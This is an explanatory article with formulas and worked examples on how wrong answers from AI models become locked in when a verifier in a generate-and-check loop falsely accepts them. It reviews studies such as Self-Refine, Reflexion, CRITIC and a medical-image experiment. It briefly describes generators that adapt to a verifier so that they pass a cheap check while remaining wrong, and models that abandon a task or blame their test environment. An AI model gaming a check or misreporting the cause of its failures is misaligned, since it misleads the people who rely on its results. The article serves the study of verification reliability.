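# How false verification locks in wrong answers in actor-verifier loops

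## How a generate-and-check loop works and how an error locks in

In an actor-verifier loop, an AI model proposes an answer and a verifier judges whether it goes out or goes back for another attempt. The *actor*, which many papers call the generator, produces and revises the answer. The *verifier* can be the same model in a fresh context, another model, a set of tests or a proof checker. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives the examples of code generation filtered by unit tests, theorem proving with proof checkers and mathematical reasoning with trained verifiers. Any of these verifiers can pass a wrong answer. If the loop then has no further chance to correct it, the answer stays wrong because it passed the check, an outcome called *lock-in*.

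Early versions of this loop built on large language models (LLMs) appeared in the spring of 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one LLM to write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave an LLM agent an evaluator and a memory of written lessons from its failed attempts. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let the model consult a search engine or run code before it criticised its own output.

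### The steps of the loop

1. The actor receives a task and writes a *candidate*: an answer, a plan or a piece of code.
2. The verifier receives the task and the candidate, without the true answer, and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. In the loop that Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, built for questions about medical images, the verifier writes "correct" or "incorrect", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief justification.
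3. A stopping rule reads the verdict. On acceptance, most loops return the candidate. On rejection, the actor gets its candidate back together with the explanation and writes a new one, which goes to step 2.
4. A round limit ends the process if no candidate passes. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

Designs differ in what they return when the loop reaches its limit. The published CRITIC algorithm returns the latest revision unchecked. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), an agent architecture modelled on software testing, returns no answer and reports which check failed.

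*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. In round *k*, the system queries the verifier *M* separate times about the current plan, counts the acceptances, and then either commits to the plan or repairs it. It bases this decision only on the history of plans and counts. The plan's actual validity is a separate variable that the history does not include.

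A hypothetical run shows how the loop can go wrong. A clinic hires a machine from 3 March to 17 April, both days included, and asks how many days it must pay for. The right answer is 46 days, 29 in March and 17 in April. The loop can run for at most four rounds.

| Round | Candidate | Verdict and explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 days (30 − 3 = 27, plus 17) | Incorrect: March has 31 days | Revise |
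| 2 | 45 days (31 − 3 = 28, plus 17) | Correct: 31 − 3 = 28, and 28 + 17 = 45 | Stop, return 45 |

The verifier caught a calendar error but then repeated the actor's subtraction, which drops 3 March from the count. Two rounds of the budget remain unused. Someone reading the log would see that the verifier found an error, the actor corrected it and the verifier approved the correction, so the loop would appear to be working.

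### The two errors a verifier can make

| | Candidate is right | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Verifier rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right candidates that it fails. Wu and colleagues subtract both rates from 1 to get the verifier's *discrimination*, *J*. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. A verifier that passes everything has a false acceptance rate of 1 and a false rejection rate of 0, so its *J* is 0, the same as a coin toss. A verdict from a verifier with a *J* of 0 carries no information about whether the candidate is right.

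Authors use the term "false positive" in opposite senses, depending on whether "positive" means "this answer is right" or "there is an error here". For Jin and colleagues, and in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), on training with faulty verifiers, a false positive is a wrong answer that passes. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on LLM-assisted research in economic theory, it is an unfounded objection from the verifier, and a missed error is a false *negative*. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) also counts false positives among valid claims, and Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, uses "false-positive rate" for legitimate questions that a business agent turns away. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses less ambiguous terms, calling it a soundness mistake to accept something wrong and a completeness mistake to reject something right.

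The denominator of a reported false positive rate also varies. Shinn and colleagues report a rate of 16.3% for their coding agent on MBPP, a benchmark of Python exercises. They define it as the probability that a program is wrong *given that it passed the agent's own tests*, so the figure is a share of accepted programs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80 programs in 100 are right and 20 are wrong, and that the tests pass 77 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Then 15 of the 92 accepted programs are wrong, which is 16.3%, but the false acceptance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The published percentage alone does not determine the false acceptance rate, since the share of errors among accepted answers can be low just because the actor seldom errs.

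### Three routes to lock-in

In the clinic run, the loop ended when the verifier accepted an answer. This is the most common design and the most direct way for an error to lock in, because a false rejection leads to another round but a false acceptance ends the loop. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that when a system regenerates until something passes, every answer it returns has passed the check, so rejecting right answers reduces throughput and accepting wrong ones reduces correctness. Shinn and colleagues also preferred false rejections, because their agent might recognise a bad test and keep its code, whereas a wrong program that passes is submitted too early.

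Self-Refine already had this problem in 2023. On maths word problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, and the whole procedure raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain to the model's failure to notice errors. If the 94% approval rate and the 74.8% initial accuracy cover the same problems, then at least 19.2% of all solutions were wrong but approved, which is about three quarters of the wrong ones. When an external source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points, so the model could fix a fair number of its mistakes once they were pointed out.

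A loop can also continue after the verifier accepts an answer, with the favourable verdict given to the actor as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five turns with six small open-weight vision-language models and measured lock-in directly. At each turn, a fresh verifier judged the current answer. The actor's next prompt contained that answer, the verdict and the verifier's explanation, followed by a request to look at the image again and provide a corrected answer. After a false acceptance, the actor was therefore asked to correct an answer that the same prompt described as correct, with a reason attached. Self-Refine keeps all earlier answers and comments in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating old mistakes, so mistaken praise would stay there too.

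The remaining way an error locks in is through later work that uses the accepted result as a premise. The clinic's system might next multiply 45 days by a daily rate of £20 and enter £900 in a budget instead of the correct £920. A verifier that checks the multiplication will correctly pass it, because the error is in the day count, which the verifier has already approved. Dastidar describes the same cascade in tasks with many tool calls, where a misread value at step two leads to a wrong filter at step three and a wrong answer at step six.

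Some designs make this passing-on explicit. Afoud and Wu propose a ledger that records a result only when a verifier accepts it. The system assembles the context for later steps from this ledger, and the component that executes a subtask never reads earlier transcripts. They specified this memory but did not build it for their pilot. The ledger would keep failed attempts out of later context, but a falsely accepted result would enter it with the same standing as a sound one. Training can also pass errors on. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that if a system trains a model on its own accepted outputs, each false acceptance becomes a label, and the model learns to reproduce the errors that the verifier cannot catch.

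### Errors that persist unchecked, and actors that exploit the check

A wrong answer can stay wrong without any false acceptance. Shinn and colleagues saw this in their baseline agents, which had no reflection step. In simulated household tasks, a typical failed agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up, and continued for many actions without going back. In question answering, the baselines never solved a question on a later trial if they had failed it on the first, even though the sampling settings allowed different answers. The grader compared each answer with the known solution, so it was not accepting wrong ones. An experiment that only counts wrong answers at the end of a loop will overstate lock-in. It needs a comparison run in which the check is absent or perfect.

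Exploitation and lock-in differ in where the error comes from. Hegazy and colleagues study generators that adapt to the verifier's past outputs and can therefore search for candidates that score well on a check that uses few resources but fail one that uses more. A verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can then accumulate false acceptances. In lock-in, the mistake is there at the start and the verifier misses it, so the actor need not adapt. A loop that only resamples until something passes falls in between, because nothing in it learns, but the wrong answers it returns are the kind its verifier fails to detect.

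Lock-in also doesn't account for every wrong final answer. Wu and colleagues illustrate a case in which the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier accepts the broken version. This case also ends in a false acceptance, but the loop started with a right answer.

### Where a verifier gets its information

The information a verifier has that the actor lacked is a better guide to what it can catch than the verifier's name is.

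| Source of information | Example | Wrong candidates that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's own model, asked again | The feedback step of Madaan and colleagues; the verifier of Jin and colleagues | Those with an error that the model makes again |
| A different model | The 4-billion-parameter model that screens questions for false premises in Dastidar's system | Those with an error that both models make |
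| Retrieved documents | The Google search of Gou and colleagues | Those that the retrieved text supports or leaves open |
| Running the candidate | The unit tests of Shinn and colleagues; the spreadsheet recalculation in Dastidar's system | Those whose fault the run does not expose |
| A fixed rule | Proof checkers; the deterministic "gates" of Afoud and Wu | Those wrong in a way that the rule does not express |

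Real systems often mix these. In CRITIC, the search engine supplies text, but the LLM writes the query, reads the result and writes the critique. In Reflexion, a computer runs the tests, but the agent writes them. Fixed rules return the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong. For example, one of Afoud and Wu's gates checks whether the agent's answer appears in the text its tools returned, so it would pass a wrong name that appears on a retrieved page.

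Gou and colleagues tested how much the outside information mattered by removing the search tool and having the model generate the evidence itself. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, ChatGPT's first answers matched the reference 32.7% of the time. The loop with search raised this to 40.3%, while the loop without it reached only 33.1%. With the older text-davinci-003 on another question set, AmbigNQ, the loop without search lowered the score from 44.2% to 42.0%. These are 2023 models, so the absolute scores are only of historical interest, but the comparison holds the model and prompts fixed, and most of the gain disappeared when search was removed.

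### The assumption that checking is easier than solving

The usual reason for expecting a model to catch a mistake it has just made is that recognising a solution is easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the psychology of memory, where recognition is easier than recall, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the common short version, which is that generating a solution requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not.

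For example, solving *x*³ + *x* = 30 takes some algebra or trial and error, but checking the candidate 3 takes only one substitution, which gives 27 + 3 = 30. The candidate 4 gives 68, so it fails. The check uses none of the steps that produced the candidate, so a mistake in the algebra can't affect it.

Suppose a model is asked which lung has collapsed in a chest X-ray, and its candidate answer is "the left". The verifier cannot check this answer by substitution. It has to repeat the original task of finding the collapsed lung and working out its side, bearing in mind that the patient's left appears on the right of the image. A model that mixed up the sides when answering may well mix them up again when checking. Jin and colleagues warn that verification can in this way become a second judgement of nearly the same problem, made this time with a plausible answer in view.

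The evidence on the general claim is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to frontier maths problems step by step, and all three consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they solved correctly. This supports the claim, but beating the solve rate is easier than it looks. A verifier that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the solve rate. A higher score shows that a model rejects more wrong steps than right ones, but not how many wrong steps it still accepts.

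For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* reports that earlier work with the Qwen-2 model found no advantage for checking over generating. Its own experiments with synthetic facts found a robust advantage, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. For some tasks, checking is harder than generating. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two non-isomorphic graphs, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Producing such a pair is easy, because two graphs with different numbers of edges are never isomorphic. Checking an arbitrary pair is much harder. The paper calls this problem NP-hard, which nobody has proved, but no known fast method works for every pair.

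## What happened to wrong answers in a five-turn loop

Jin and colleagues used their questions about medical images to measure how often a model passes its own wrong answers in a single check, and then what happened to wrong answers over five checks with feedback. Their paper first appeared in May 2026. For the second version, dated 20 November 2026, they changed the verifier's prompt and reported a new set of loop runs. The main results come from that version.

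### A single check

The experiment used six open-weight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Three are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three are medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). All have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

The questions came from five datasets. VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover radiology, PathVQA covers pathology, PMC-VQA draws on figures from biomedical papers, and MedXpertQA has expert-level questions.

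Each model answered each question once, and the researchers kept that answer fixed. The same model then received the image, the question and the "proposed answer" in a fresh context and had to judge it correct or incorrect. Afterwards, a separate language model compared the answers with the reference answers.

On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate.

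| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Discrimination (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 36.0% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 29.7% | 0.14 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 19.8% | 0.13 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 16.9% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 6.7% | 0.06 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 2.8% | 0.05 |

Jin and colleagues report the percentages in the first column, which are averages over the five datasets. The other two columns are calculated from their figures for balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

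Phi-4-Multimodal accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones, so its verdicts were only slightly more informative than the other models'. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted nearly every answer. As verifiers, the six models accepted an average of 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.10.

At the start of the loop experiment, about 41 of every 100 answers were right. Verifiers with these average rates would accept 33 of those 41 and 42 of the 59 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would still be more likely wrong than right.

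### Five checks with feedback

The loop started from the same frozen answers. At each of five turns, a fresh verifier judged the current answer, and its verdict and explanation went into the actor's next prompt. That prompt included a request for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, and the loop continued even if the verifier accepted the answer.

The main comparison had 6,000 runs with ordinary verification, 200 for each combination of model and dataset. At the start, 41.20% of the answers were right and about 3,530 were wrong. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end of the loop but had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. The rest were also still wrong, but the verifier had rejected them in its last verdict. Mean accuracy over all runs fell to 38.58%.

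The range from 66.9% to 96.0% could be a spread over the six models, but not over the five datasets. An answer can't end accepted unless a verifier accepted it at least once, and the share of initially wrong answers accepted *at least once*, averaged by dataset, was between about 86% and 91%. By model, that share was about 73% for Phi-4-Multimodal and about 96% for Gemma-4 and HuatuoGPT-Vision.

Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller stress test on two of the datasets, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, with 696 runs per model. By the fifth turn, 75.9% to 98.5% of the initially wrong runs had received at least one false acceptance, depending on the model. Accuracy fell for five of the six models. Qwen3-VL lost the most, 17.2 points, while HuatuoGPT-Vision changed by 0.3 points. The researchers describe this as a bounded test and don't take it as evidence that every feedback loop degrades. The text gives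 every model five turns, but a figure caption mentions runs that stopped early, so it is unclear whether every run lasted all five.

The first version of the paper broke the loop results down by type of question. Its verifier could also answer "uncertain", and the actor revised four times. Across seven task types, 2.2% to 3.8% of initially wrong answers became right, and 69.5% to 87.1% ended wrong and accepted. Counting and measuring questions had the lowest share of accepted errors, and the other six types were all above 79%. The broad result was the same in both versions despite the change of prompt, but they share most of their design, so they aren't independent replications.

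### Accepted once or accepted at the end

In the 6,000-run comparison, the verifier had accepted at least one wrong answer in 87.67% of the initially wrong runs by the fifth check. This cumulative false acceptance rate includes runs where the verifier rejected the next answer or the actor later found the right one. The accepted wrong answer may also differ from the one the run started with.

In any loop, the number of answers that are right or wrong at least once can differ from the number at the end. *BiVerify* (2026), on a method for correcting mathematical answers, reports both counts for repairs. Of the initially wrong answers, 288 became right at some point, but only 261 were right at the end because 27 had become wrong again. The better measure of lock-in is the share of answers that end wrong and accepted, which Jin and colleagues report. The cumulative figure is easy to mistake for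 this final share.

The cumulative figure is useful in practice because most deployed loops stop at the first acceptance. Such a loop would follow the same steps as the experiment until a verifier accepted an answer, then return that answer. The cumulative count would overstate the errors returned if a run had a right answer accepted before its first false acceptance, but with so few corrections by the end, this is unlikely to have happened often. So 87.67% is probably close to the share of initial errors that these six models would have returned as approved within five checks.

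The first version also reports that cumulative false acceptance rose significantly between the first and last checks for all seven task types. The significance test is weak evidence, because a cumulative count can't fall. The size of the rise is more useful, and ranged from 3.3 percentage points for recognising the type of scan to 11.5 for counting and measuring. In every task type, at least 69.5% of initially wrong answers were eventually accepted, so most of these had already passed the first check.

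The fall in mean accuracy measures the net effect of repairs and damage, not how many wrong answers were locked in. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that accuracy rises only when a loop repairs a wrong answer and falls only when it damages a correct one. An answer that stays wrong has no effect, so a loop could lock in all its initial errors and finish with the accuracy it started with.

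The drop of 2.62 points must therefore come from right answers that the loop changed to wrong ones. In 6,000 runs, the drop is a net loss of about 157 right answers. The loop also corrected some wrong answers, between 53 and 208 if the overall repair rate lay within the reported range of 1.5% to 5.9%. Adding these to the net loss, the loop would have changed between about 210 and 365 right answers to wrong ones, or roughly 8% to 15% of those that were right at the start.

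The revision prompt probably caused some of this damage. It asked the actor for a corrected answer even when the original was right and the verifier had agreed with it. A sensible product would leave an accepted answer alone, so this experiment is a poor guide to how much damage such a product would suffer. For wrong answers, the same wording should have worked against lock-in, since it asked the actor to change an answer the verifier had just approved, but very few of those answers became right.

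### The missing comparison

The experiment shows that most wrong answers were still wrong at the end of the loop and had been accepted by a verifier. It is harder to tell whether they stayed wrong because a verifier accepted them, since that depends on what would have happened without the verdict.

Suppose that 95 of 100 wrong answers are still wrong after a loop with verdicts. A second loop starts from the same 100 answers, but its prompt contains only the old answer and the request to look again, with no verdict or explanation. If 93 are still wrong after the second loop, the verdicts account for two of the 95 errors. If 60 are still wrong, the verdicts account for 35.

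Jin and colleagues report no run of that second kind. In the first version of the paper, they argue that an acceptance and its explanation steer the actor towards keeping its answer, citing the fact that accuracy tended to fall more on task types where more false acceptances built up. But difficult questions could produce that pattern without any steering, because a model that can't read an image well will be bad at both answering questions about it and checking the answers.

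Two other results in the paper suggest that most of these errors would have persisted anyway. When the models answered a sample of questions again without seeing their old answers or a verdict, they corrected only 8.3% of their errors. The paper's own stricter checking method, MirageCheck, cut cumulative false acceptance in the loop to 42.72%, but final accuracy was 41.27%, almost the same as at the start.

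The loop's repair rate of 1.5% to 5.9% is lower than the 8.3% for answering afresh, so the feedback may have prevented a few corrections. The gap is only weak evidence of this because the two measurements used different samples and prompts, and answering afresh removes the old answer from view as well as the verdict.

A much larger model with no verifier can repair just as small a share of its wrong answers. In *RefineBench* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 refined its own answers over several turns without outside guidance. At the first refinement, 42.7% of its answers stayed right and 53.3% stayed wrong. If all the published transition percentages are shares of the same total, about 1.4% went from wrong to right, a repair rate of under 3% among the wrong answers. That rate is within the range for the small medical loops, where the actor did receive verdicts.

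Other errors disappear when the model tries again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked frontier models questions from the American law-school admission test, five times each, and concluded that the models' errors were deterministic. On one official test of 77 questions, GPT-5's few errors did recur in all five samples. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5 got about 28 wrong at the first attempt, and a majority vote over the five samples corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong.

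Repair rates without a verifier range from a few per cent to almost two thirds, so no general figure can replace the missing comparison. That comparison has to use the same models and questions as the loop.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) makes such a comparison on a very different task. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, tried over several rounds to rediscover 20 known algorithms. Its average recovery rate was 20.5% with no verifier, 30.1% when it acted as its own verifier, and 36.6% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as verifier. Without feedback, the models' outputs grew shorter from round to round, and sometimes a model stopped working on the problem or attributed its failures to the testing environment.

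So same-model feedback was better than none for that task, although it did not help with algorithms the model never recovered, since coverage was 50% in all three conditions. The difference from the medical loop may be partly due to the testing environment, which could reveal failures the verifier missed. In the medical loop, the actor's only feedback on its answer came from the verifier and from its own second look at the image.

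### Other subjects and larger models

Medical images seem to be an unusually bad case. Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower on general-domain benchmarks. If that gap applied to the overall average of 71.0%, models of this size would still accept between 37% and 49% of wrong answers outside medicine, and a loop would give them several chances to accept the same mistake.

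Results vary considerably for loops in other subjects. *BiVerify* combines forward and backward verification of mathematical answers. It corrected 261 wrong answers, made 22 right ones wrong, and raised accuracy by 20.1 points. Most of the gain came early, though later checks still corrected some unresolved answers at a diminishing rate. Repeated checking can therefore correct far more answers than it damages when the verdicts are informative enough.

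*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a drift in the opposite direction from the medical loop. Answers the model judged correct left the loop, and the rest went back for correction. Over successive rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones, so the loop made more right answers wrong than it corrected. A system with that problem needs protection against rejecting right answers, which a stricter verifier would do more often.

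In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a single model reviewed work in a fresh context, and additional rounds of review reduced the benefit of that separation. The paper suggests that repeated exchanges with one model don't add a different view. This result is closer to the medical one, though it concerns the value of extra review and doesn't measure how many initial errors were eventually accepted.

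*Hard2Verify* tested frontier models on a single check, without any revision. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, judged their own and each other's responses to difficult maths problems. Gemini accepted 92.86% of its own correct responses and 85.09% of GPT-5's correct responses. It was also worse at catching errors in its own responses than in the other two models' responses.

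GPT-5 missed Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors most often, which makes it a more reliable judge of its own work than Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest verifier of the three, struggled to find errors in the stronger models' answers. A five-turn loop might therefore lock in far more errors when Gemini checks itself than when GPT-5 checks itself, but an experiment with only one check can't show how either model would revise after a false acceptance.

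## How likely a wrong answer is to end up accepted

How many wrong answers a loop accepts depends on how often the actor repairs rejected answers, as well as on the verifier's error rate on a single check. If the actor fails to repair a rejected answer, the verifier may wrongly accept it on the next check. Wu and colleagues describe this process with four probabilities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
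|---|---|---|
| ρ₀ | False acceptance | The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate |
| ρ₁ | False rejection | The chance that the verifier rejects a right candidate |
| α | Repair | The chance that a revision makes a wrong candidate right |
| β | Damage | The chance that a revision makes a right candidate wrong |

The verifier's discrimination, *J*, is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. Wu and colleagues use the model to decide when a loop should stop revising, and the same probabilities give the chance of lock-in. The lock-in calculations here are illustrations that use their definitions but don't appear in their paper. The values are invented unless they come from a named study.

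### A loop that stops at the first acceptance

Suppose that a loop returns the first candidate its verifier accepts. At the start of a round, let *c* be the share of all tasks with a right candidate waiting for a check, and *w* the share with a wrong one. The verifier accepts *c*(1 − ρ₁) right candidates and *w*ρ₀ wrong ones, and those tasks are finished. The actor revises the rest, so the next round starts with

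*c*′ = *c*ρ₁(1 − β) + *w*(1 − ρ₀)α

*w*′ = *c*ρ₁β + *w*(1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)

The first line counts right candidates that stayed right after the verifier falsely rejected them, plus wrong ones that the verifier caught and the actor repaired. The second line counts right candidates that the revision made wrong, plus wrong ones that the verifier caught but the actor failed to repair.

The chance of lock-in is simplest to derive if the verifier never rejects a right answer and the loop has no round limit. Call this chance *L*. A wrong answer passes its first check with probability ρ₀. With probability (1 − ρ₀)α, the verifier catches it and the actor repairs it, after which the verifier is certain to accept the right answer. Otherwise the answer is still wrong and faces the next check with the same chance *L* as before. So

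*L* = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)*L*, which gives *L* = ρ₀ / (ρ₀ + α − ρ₀α)

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ₀ = 0.10 | 53% | 27% | 16% |
| ρ₀ = 0.40 | 87% | 69% | 53% |
| ρ₀ = 0.71 | 96% | 89% | 80% |

Lock-in is more likely than a false acceptance on a single check, unless every repair succeeds, because each failed repair gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. If 30% of repairs succeed (α = 0.3), a verifier that passes 40% of wrong answers per check eventually accepts 69% of them. To keep lock-in below 10% with the same actor, the verifier could pass only about 3% of wrong answers per check. Improving the actor helps little when the verifier is poor. At a false acceptance rate of 0.71, doubling α from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers lock-in only from 89% to 80%, because the verifier accepts most wrong answers on the first check.

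*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a related loop that stops only after five acceptances in a row. The formula gives the same value of *L* if one acceptance is enough and the verifier never rejects a right answer. The paper also proves that the loop reaches the right answer at most half the time when the chance of passing all five checks is at least as high as the chance of repair.

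When the loop has no limit, false rejections can raise the chance of lock-in but never lower it. The verifier might reject a repaired answer, and the actor might then make it wrong again.

### A worked example

Suppose the actor's first answer is right in 50 of 100 tasks, with ρ₀ = 0.4, ρ₁ = 0.1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

In the first round, the verifier accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It sends back 5 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Revision makes 1 of the 5 right answers wrong and corrects 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so the second round starts with 13 right answers and 22 wrong ones.

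| Round | Right, awaiting check | Wrong, awaiting check | Accepted right so far | Accepted wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 56.7 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 63.1 | 34.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 35.5 |

The loop raises accuracy from 50% to 64.5% but locks in 69% of the initial errors. Out of 100 tasks, 35.5 end with a wrong answer, and nearly all of those were wrong from the start. Fewer than one task in 100 goes from a right first answer to a wrong final one.

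With ρ₀ at 0.71 and the other values unchanged, 54.4% of the loop's final answers are right. That is still an improvement of 4.4 points, but 89% of the initial errors are now locked in.

### Estimates from measured rates

Wu and colleagues measured the four probabilities in eight settings with small open-weight models. In four of them, which they call stress tests, the actor was given an altered copy of the question when revising its answer, so its repair rate there is weak evidence about ordinary use. The table covers the other four. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The last column gives *L*, calculated from the measured rates.

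| Task | Verifier | ρ₀ | α | Calculated lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B, checking its own answers | 43.8% | 42.3% | 65% |
| MATH-500 | A 7-billion-parameter model trained to score reasoning | 10.9% | 2.0% | 86% |
| BFCL, single call | Qwen2.5-7B, checking its own answers | 87.5% | 14.7% | 98% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | The benchmark's own program for running the calls | 65.9% | 4.8% | 98% |

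Including the measured false rejections and damage would raise each of these figures by less than a percentage point.

The MATH-500 verifier is by far the best of the four, but its calculated lock-in is higher than that of the small model checking its own GSM8K answers, because the actor repairs only 2% of its errors. A wrong answer therefore keeps coming back until the verifier accepts it by mistake. With a limit of five checks, the verifier would accept about 42% of the wrong answers, and about half would still be wrong and rejected. Those rejected answers aren't locked in, and a system could withhold them or pass them to a person.

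An α of 0.3 would be optimistic for the medical models of Jin and colleagues, which were right 8.3% of the time when answering from scratch. If they repaired rejected answers at that same rate, the formula would give a lock-in of 97%.

### A loop that revises every answer

Some loops revise the answer in every round, whatever the verdict. Let *Q* be the share of answers that are right. After one more revision, it becomes

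*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*)α

The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that *Q*β = (1 − *Q*)α. Solving for *Q* gives the *fixed point*, α/(α + β). The false acceptance rate doesn't appear in the equation because accepting an answer no longer ends the loop. False acceptances can still affect the result if a favourable verdict in the prompt makes the actor less likely to repair a wrong answer, which would lower α.

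If each round repairs 30% of the wrong answers (α = 0.3) and breaks 20% of the right ones (β = 0.2), the share of right answers settles at 60%. Starting from 50%, it rises to 55%, then 57.5%, and the gap to 60% halves each round. At 60%, each round still repairs 12 answers in every 100 and breaks 12 others. The set of wrong answers therefore keeps changing, and the 40% are not locked-in errors, at least if all questions are equally hard.

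If 75% of the answers were right at the start, the same actor would lower accuracy to 67.5% in one round. Reitich (2026) states in *Correction and Corruption* that a revision helps only if α is more than *Q*/(1 − *Q*) times β, where *Q* is the starting accuracy. At 75% accuracy, repair has to be over three times as likely as damage, and at 95% over 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

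Stopping at the first acceptance protects right answers from this damage. With the verifier from the worked example, a system that started with 75% of its answers right would end with about 81.5% right, because the first check would send only a tenth of its right answers back for revision.

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of loop on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model had failed to solve nine of the 60 problems even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. A loop that kept revising for 80 rounds, run many times in parallel, solved five of the nine by majority vote. A loop that stopped after five acceptances in a row solved two. This loop also stopped after ten rejections in a row, which Liu and colleagues found limited its results more than false acceptance did. The comparison therefore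 supports continued revision on very hard problems, but lock-in explains only part of the difference.

### The theory of convergence at a single rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same equation for a model that reconsiders its answer in every round. They take two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). The Confidence Level is the chance that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − β. The Critique Score is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which is α. If both stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

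*Q*ₜ = *Q*\* − (1 − α − β)ᵗ(*Q*\* − *Q*₀)

where *Q*₀ is the initial accuracy and *Q*\* is the fixed point. The distance to *Q*\* shrinks by the same factor each round, which is the theory's single rate. (Yang and colleagues use the letter α for this factor.)

One round of revision is enough to estimate everything in the formula. Yang and colleagues used the formula to predict five rounds for combinations of eight models and eight datasets, and report that the predicted curves closely matched the observed ones. They also set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to six different values between 0% and 100%, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time.

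*Q*\* is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only when a model's accuracy starts below it. When they asked the same Llama model "Are you sure?" about its GSM8K answers, its accuracy started above *Q*\* and fell towards it.

This theory doesn't include verdicts, so it can't give a probability of false acceptance. An accuracy curve also can't show whether errors are persistent. A final accuracy of 60% could mean that the model always fails the same 40% of questions, or that every question has a 40% chance of a wrong answer in any given round. Yang and colleagues' single-question version of the formula, which gives each question its own repair and damage rates, could distinguish these cases given enough repeated attempts.

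A single rate can't describe accuracy that rises and then falls, as Wu and colleagues object, but their own equation has the same limitation while α and β are constant. In the experiment where they saw such a peak, accuracy rose from 45% to 87% over two rounds and fell to 12% by the sixth. The fall began after they started giving the actor altered questions in round three, which changed its repair and damage rates. With constant rates, accuracy moves steadily towards the fixed point if α + β is below 1. If the sum is above 1, as it was in one of their eight settings, accuracy overshoots the fixed point and alternates around it.

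### Acceptance rates and correctness

Operators usually see how often the verifier accepts, but not how often the answers are right. The acceptance rate *A* includes both right and wrong answers that pass.

*A* = (1 − ρ₁)*Q* + ρ₀(1 − *Q*) = ρ₀ + *JQ*

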